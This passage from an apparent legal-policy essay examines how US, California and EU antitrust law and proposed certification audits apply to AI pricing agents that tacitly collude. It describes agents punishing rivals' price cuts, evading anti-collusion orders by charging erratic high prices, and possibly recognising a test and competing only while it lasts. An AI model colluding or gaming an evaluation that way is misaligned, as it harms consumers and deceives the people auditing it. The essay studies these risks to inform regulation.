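A full rerun raises confidentiality concerns because it needs both firms' instructions, costs and plans in one place. If the firms exchanged these files directly, the case itself could give them the means to collude, so a neutral expert should hold the files. The expert also has to be careful with outside AI services. Glad notes that most AI providers train on user input by default, so pasting both firms' files into a chatbot to search for price wars might put their secrets into a model that other companies use.

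### What current law covers

Federal enforcement has concentrated on software that pools competitors' private data. In November 2025, RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, accepted a settlement that limits it to rental data at least twelve months old, bars it from reporting rents for any area smaller than a state, and puts it under a court-appointed monitor. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, the Justice Department settled with Willow Bridge, a property manager, in July 2026 on terms that also restrict direct exchanges of pricing information between landlords.

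Courts have disagreed about when shared software amounts to price fixing. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a claim against the software company Yardi to proceed under the per se rule, which treats price fixing as illegal without a detailed study of its effects. Two courts dismissed similar claims about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Glad calls that agreement the "hinge" of these cases. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the Justice Department said in March 2025 that the per se rule can apply when competitors jointly use a pricing algorithm, even if they use it in different ways.

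None of this applies to two agents that share no private data and whose owners have never been in contact. The department told the OECD in 2017 that firms that independently adopt similar algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if that makes it easier for them to follow each other's prices. Glad's emphasis on an agreement among competitors is consistent with that. Glad also said the speech did not preview a charging theory or make law, so it is only a guide to the department's thinking.

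California's *AB 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. The law prohibits people from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or if they coerce someone else into adopting the price it recommends.

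Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that the competitor data can be public, so the past prices in an agent's market history might count. It is less clear that two firms with different instructions share an algorithm because they rent the same model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says the bill was aimed at a single algorithm serving several people, not at separate products that use the same data. Even if the two agents shared an algorithm, the plaintiff would still need to prove conspiracy or coercion.

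The committee describes coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who doesn't accept the desired price. A plaintiff might argue that an agent's retaliation against price cuts fits that description. I don't expect this argument to succeed, because the retaliation is itself a price cut, and courts are reluctant to discourage price cuts.

The law's rule on complaints may matter more in practice. A plaintiff under the Cartwright Act now has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. The difference could decide whether a plaintiff ever sees the agents' notes. The rule doesn't lower the standard of proof at trial.

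Morgan Lewis raises the question of whether federal courts will apply the rule to claims under California law. The answer is uncertain, but a current case may test it. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports on a federal lawsuit filed in June over AI pricing software. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* appears to describe the same case, in which the plaintiffs claim under state law that fuel retailers handed confidential data and pricing decisions to the company Kalibrate.

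European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" between firms as well as agreements, and the United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that they knew of it. By analogy, a proposal in an agent's inbox might not be enough to implicate the firm without evidence that someone there knew of it.

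The European Commission has also acted against public signals. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which it had container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price increases, but did not fine them. Both cases involved more than watching a competitor's current prices, which is all the two agents at 1.70 have done.

### Certification, audits and existing law

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would put the burden on firms to show, before any complaint is made, that their agents compete. The test would use secret, frequently changed markets and a variety of opponents, some collusive and some competitive. It would measure prices and profits, not what the agent writes. To pass, an agent would need both a low profit gain and sensible prices near the competitive level. The price condition would catch the agents that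 responded to an order not to collude by charging erratic, high prices.

A certificate would apply to a fixed set of instructions, and extra instructions or further training would void it. This precaution is sensible because a few phrases can change prices considerably, but firms revise their instructions often. An agent's notes also change every round and can affect its prices, so an agent might behave differently after a year in the market even if nobody had altered it. The paper also raises the possibility of an agent recognising the test and competing only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during inspections.

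The paper argues against relying on later enforcement because agents can collude without leaving usable evidence. This underestimates the evidence available, since Tran and Yu's method can reveal punishment in a copy of the market, whatever the agents' notes contain. The paper is still right that liability is a problem, because even with a better audit, proving punishment does not prove an agreement.

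Hovenkamp thinks existing law can handle much of the problem. The Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it, so a vendor that gets each customer to commit to its recommended price can be the centre of a conspiracy even if the customers never speak to each other. On this view, liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do, which works well for shared pricing services and for managers who use agents to carry out a deal. Hovenkamp acknowledges that the agreement requirement has long been a major obstacle in markets with few sellers. The two agents at 1.70 are an example of this.

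The remaining disagreement is about whether tacit collusion by software should be lawful. One argument for treating it like tacit collusion by people is that a firm shouldn't face a stricter rule just because it replaced a manager with a program. The certification paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is hard to sustain and hard to prohibit, reasons that may not hold for agents. Harrington, whose proposal rests on a similar argument, suggests using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. The commission has mostly used it in cartel cases where one firm invited another to collude and there was no evidence that the other accepted.

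Audits and certification could also support each other. If a firm's agent charged 1.47 in its certification test but 1.70 in the market, the investigator could compare its instructions and notes from the two settings to look for the cause.
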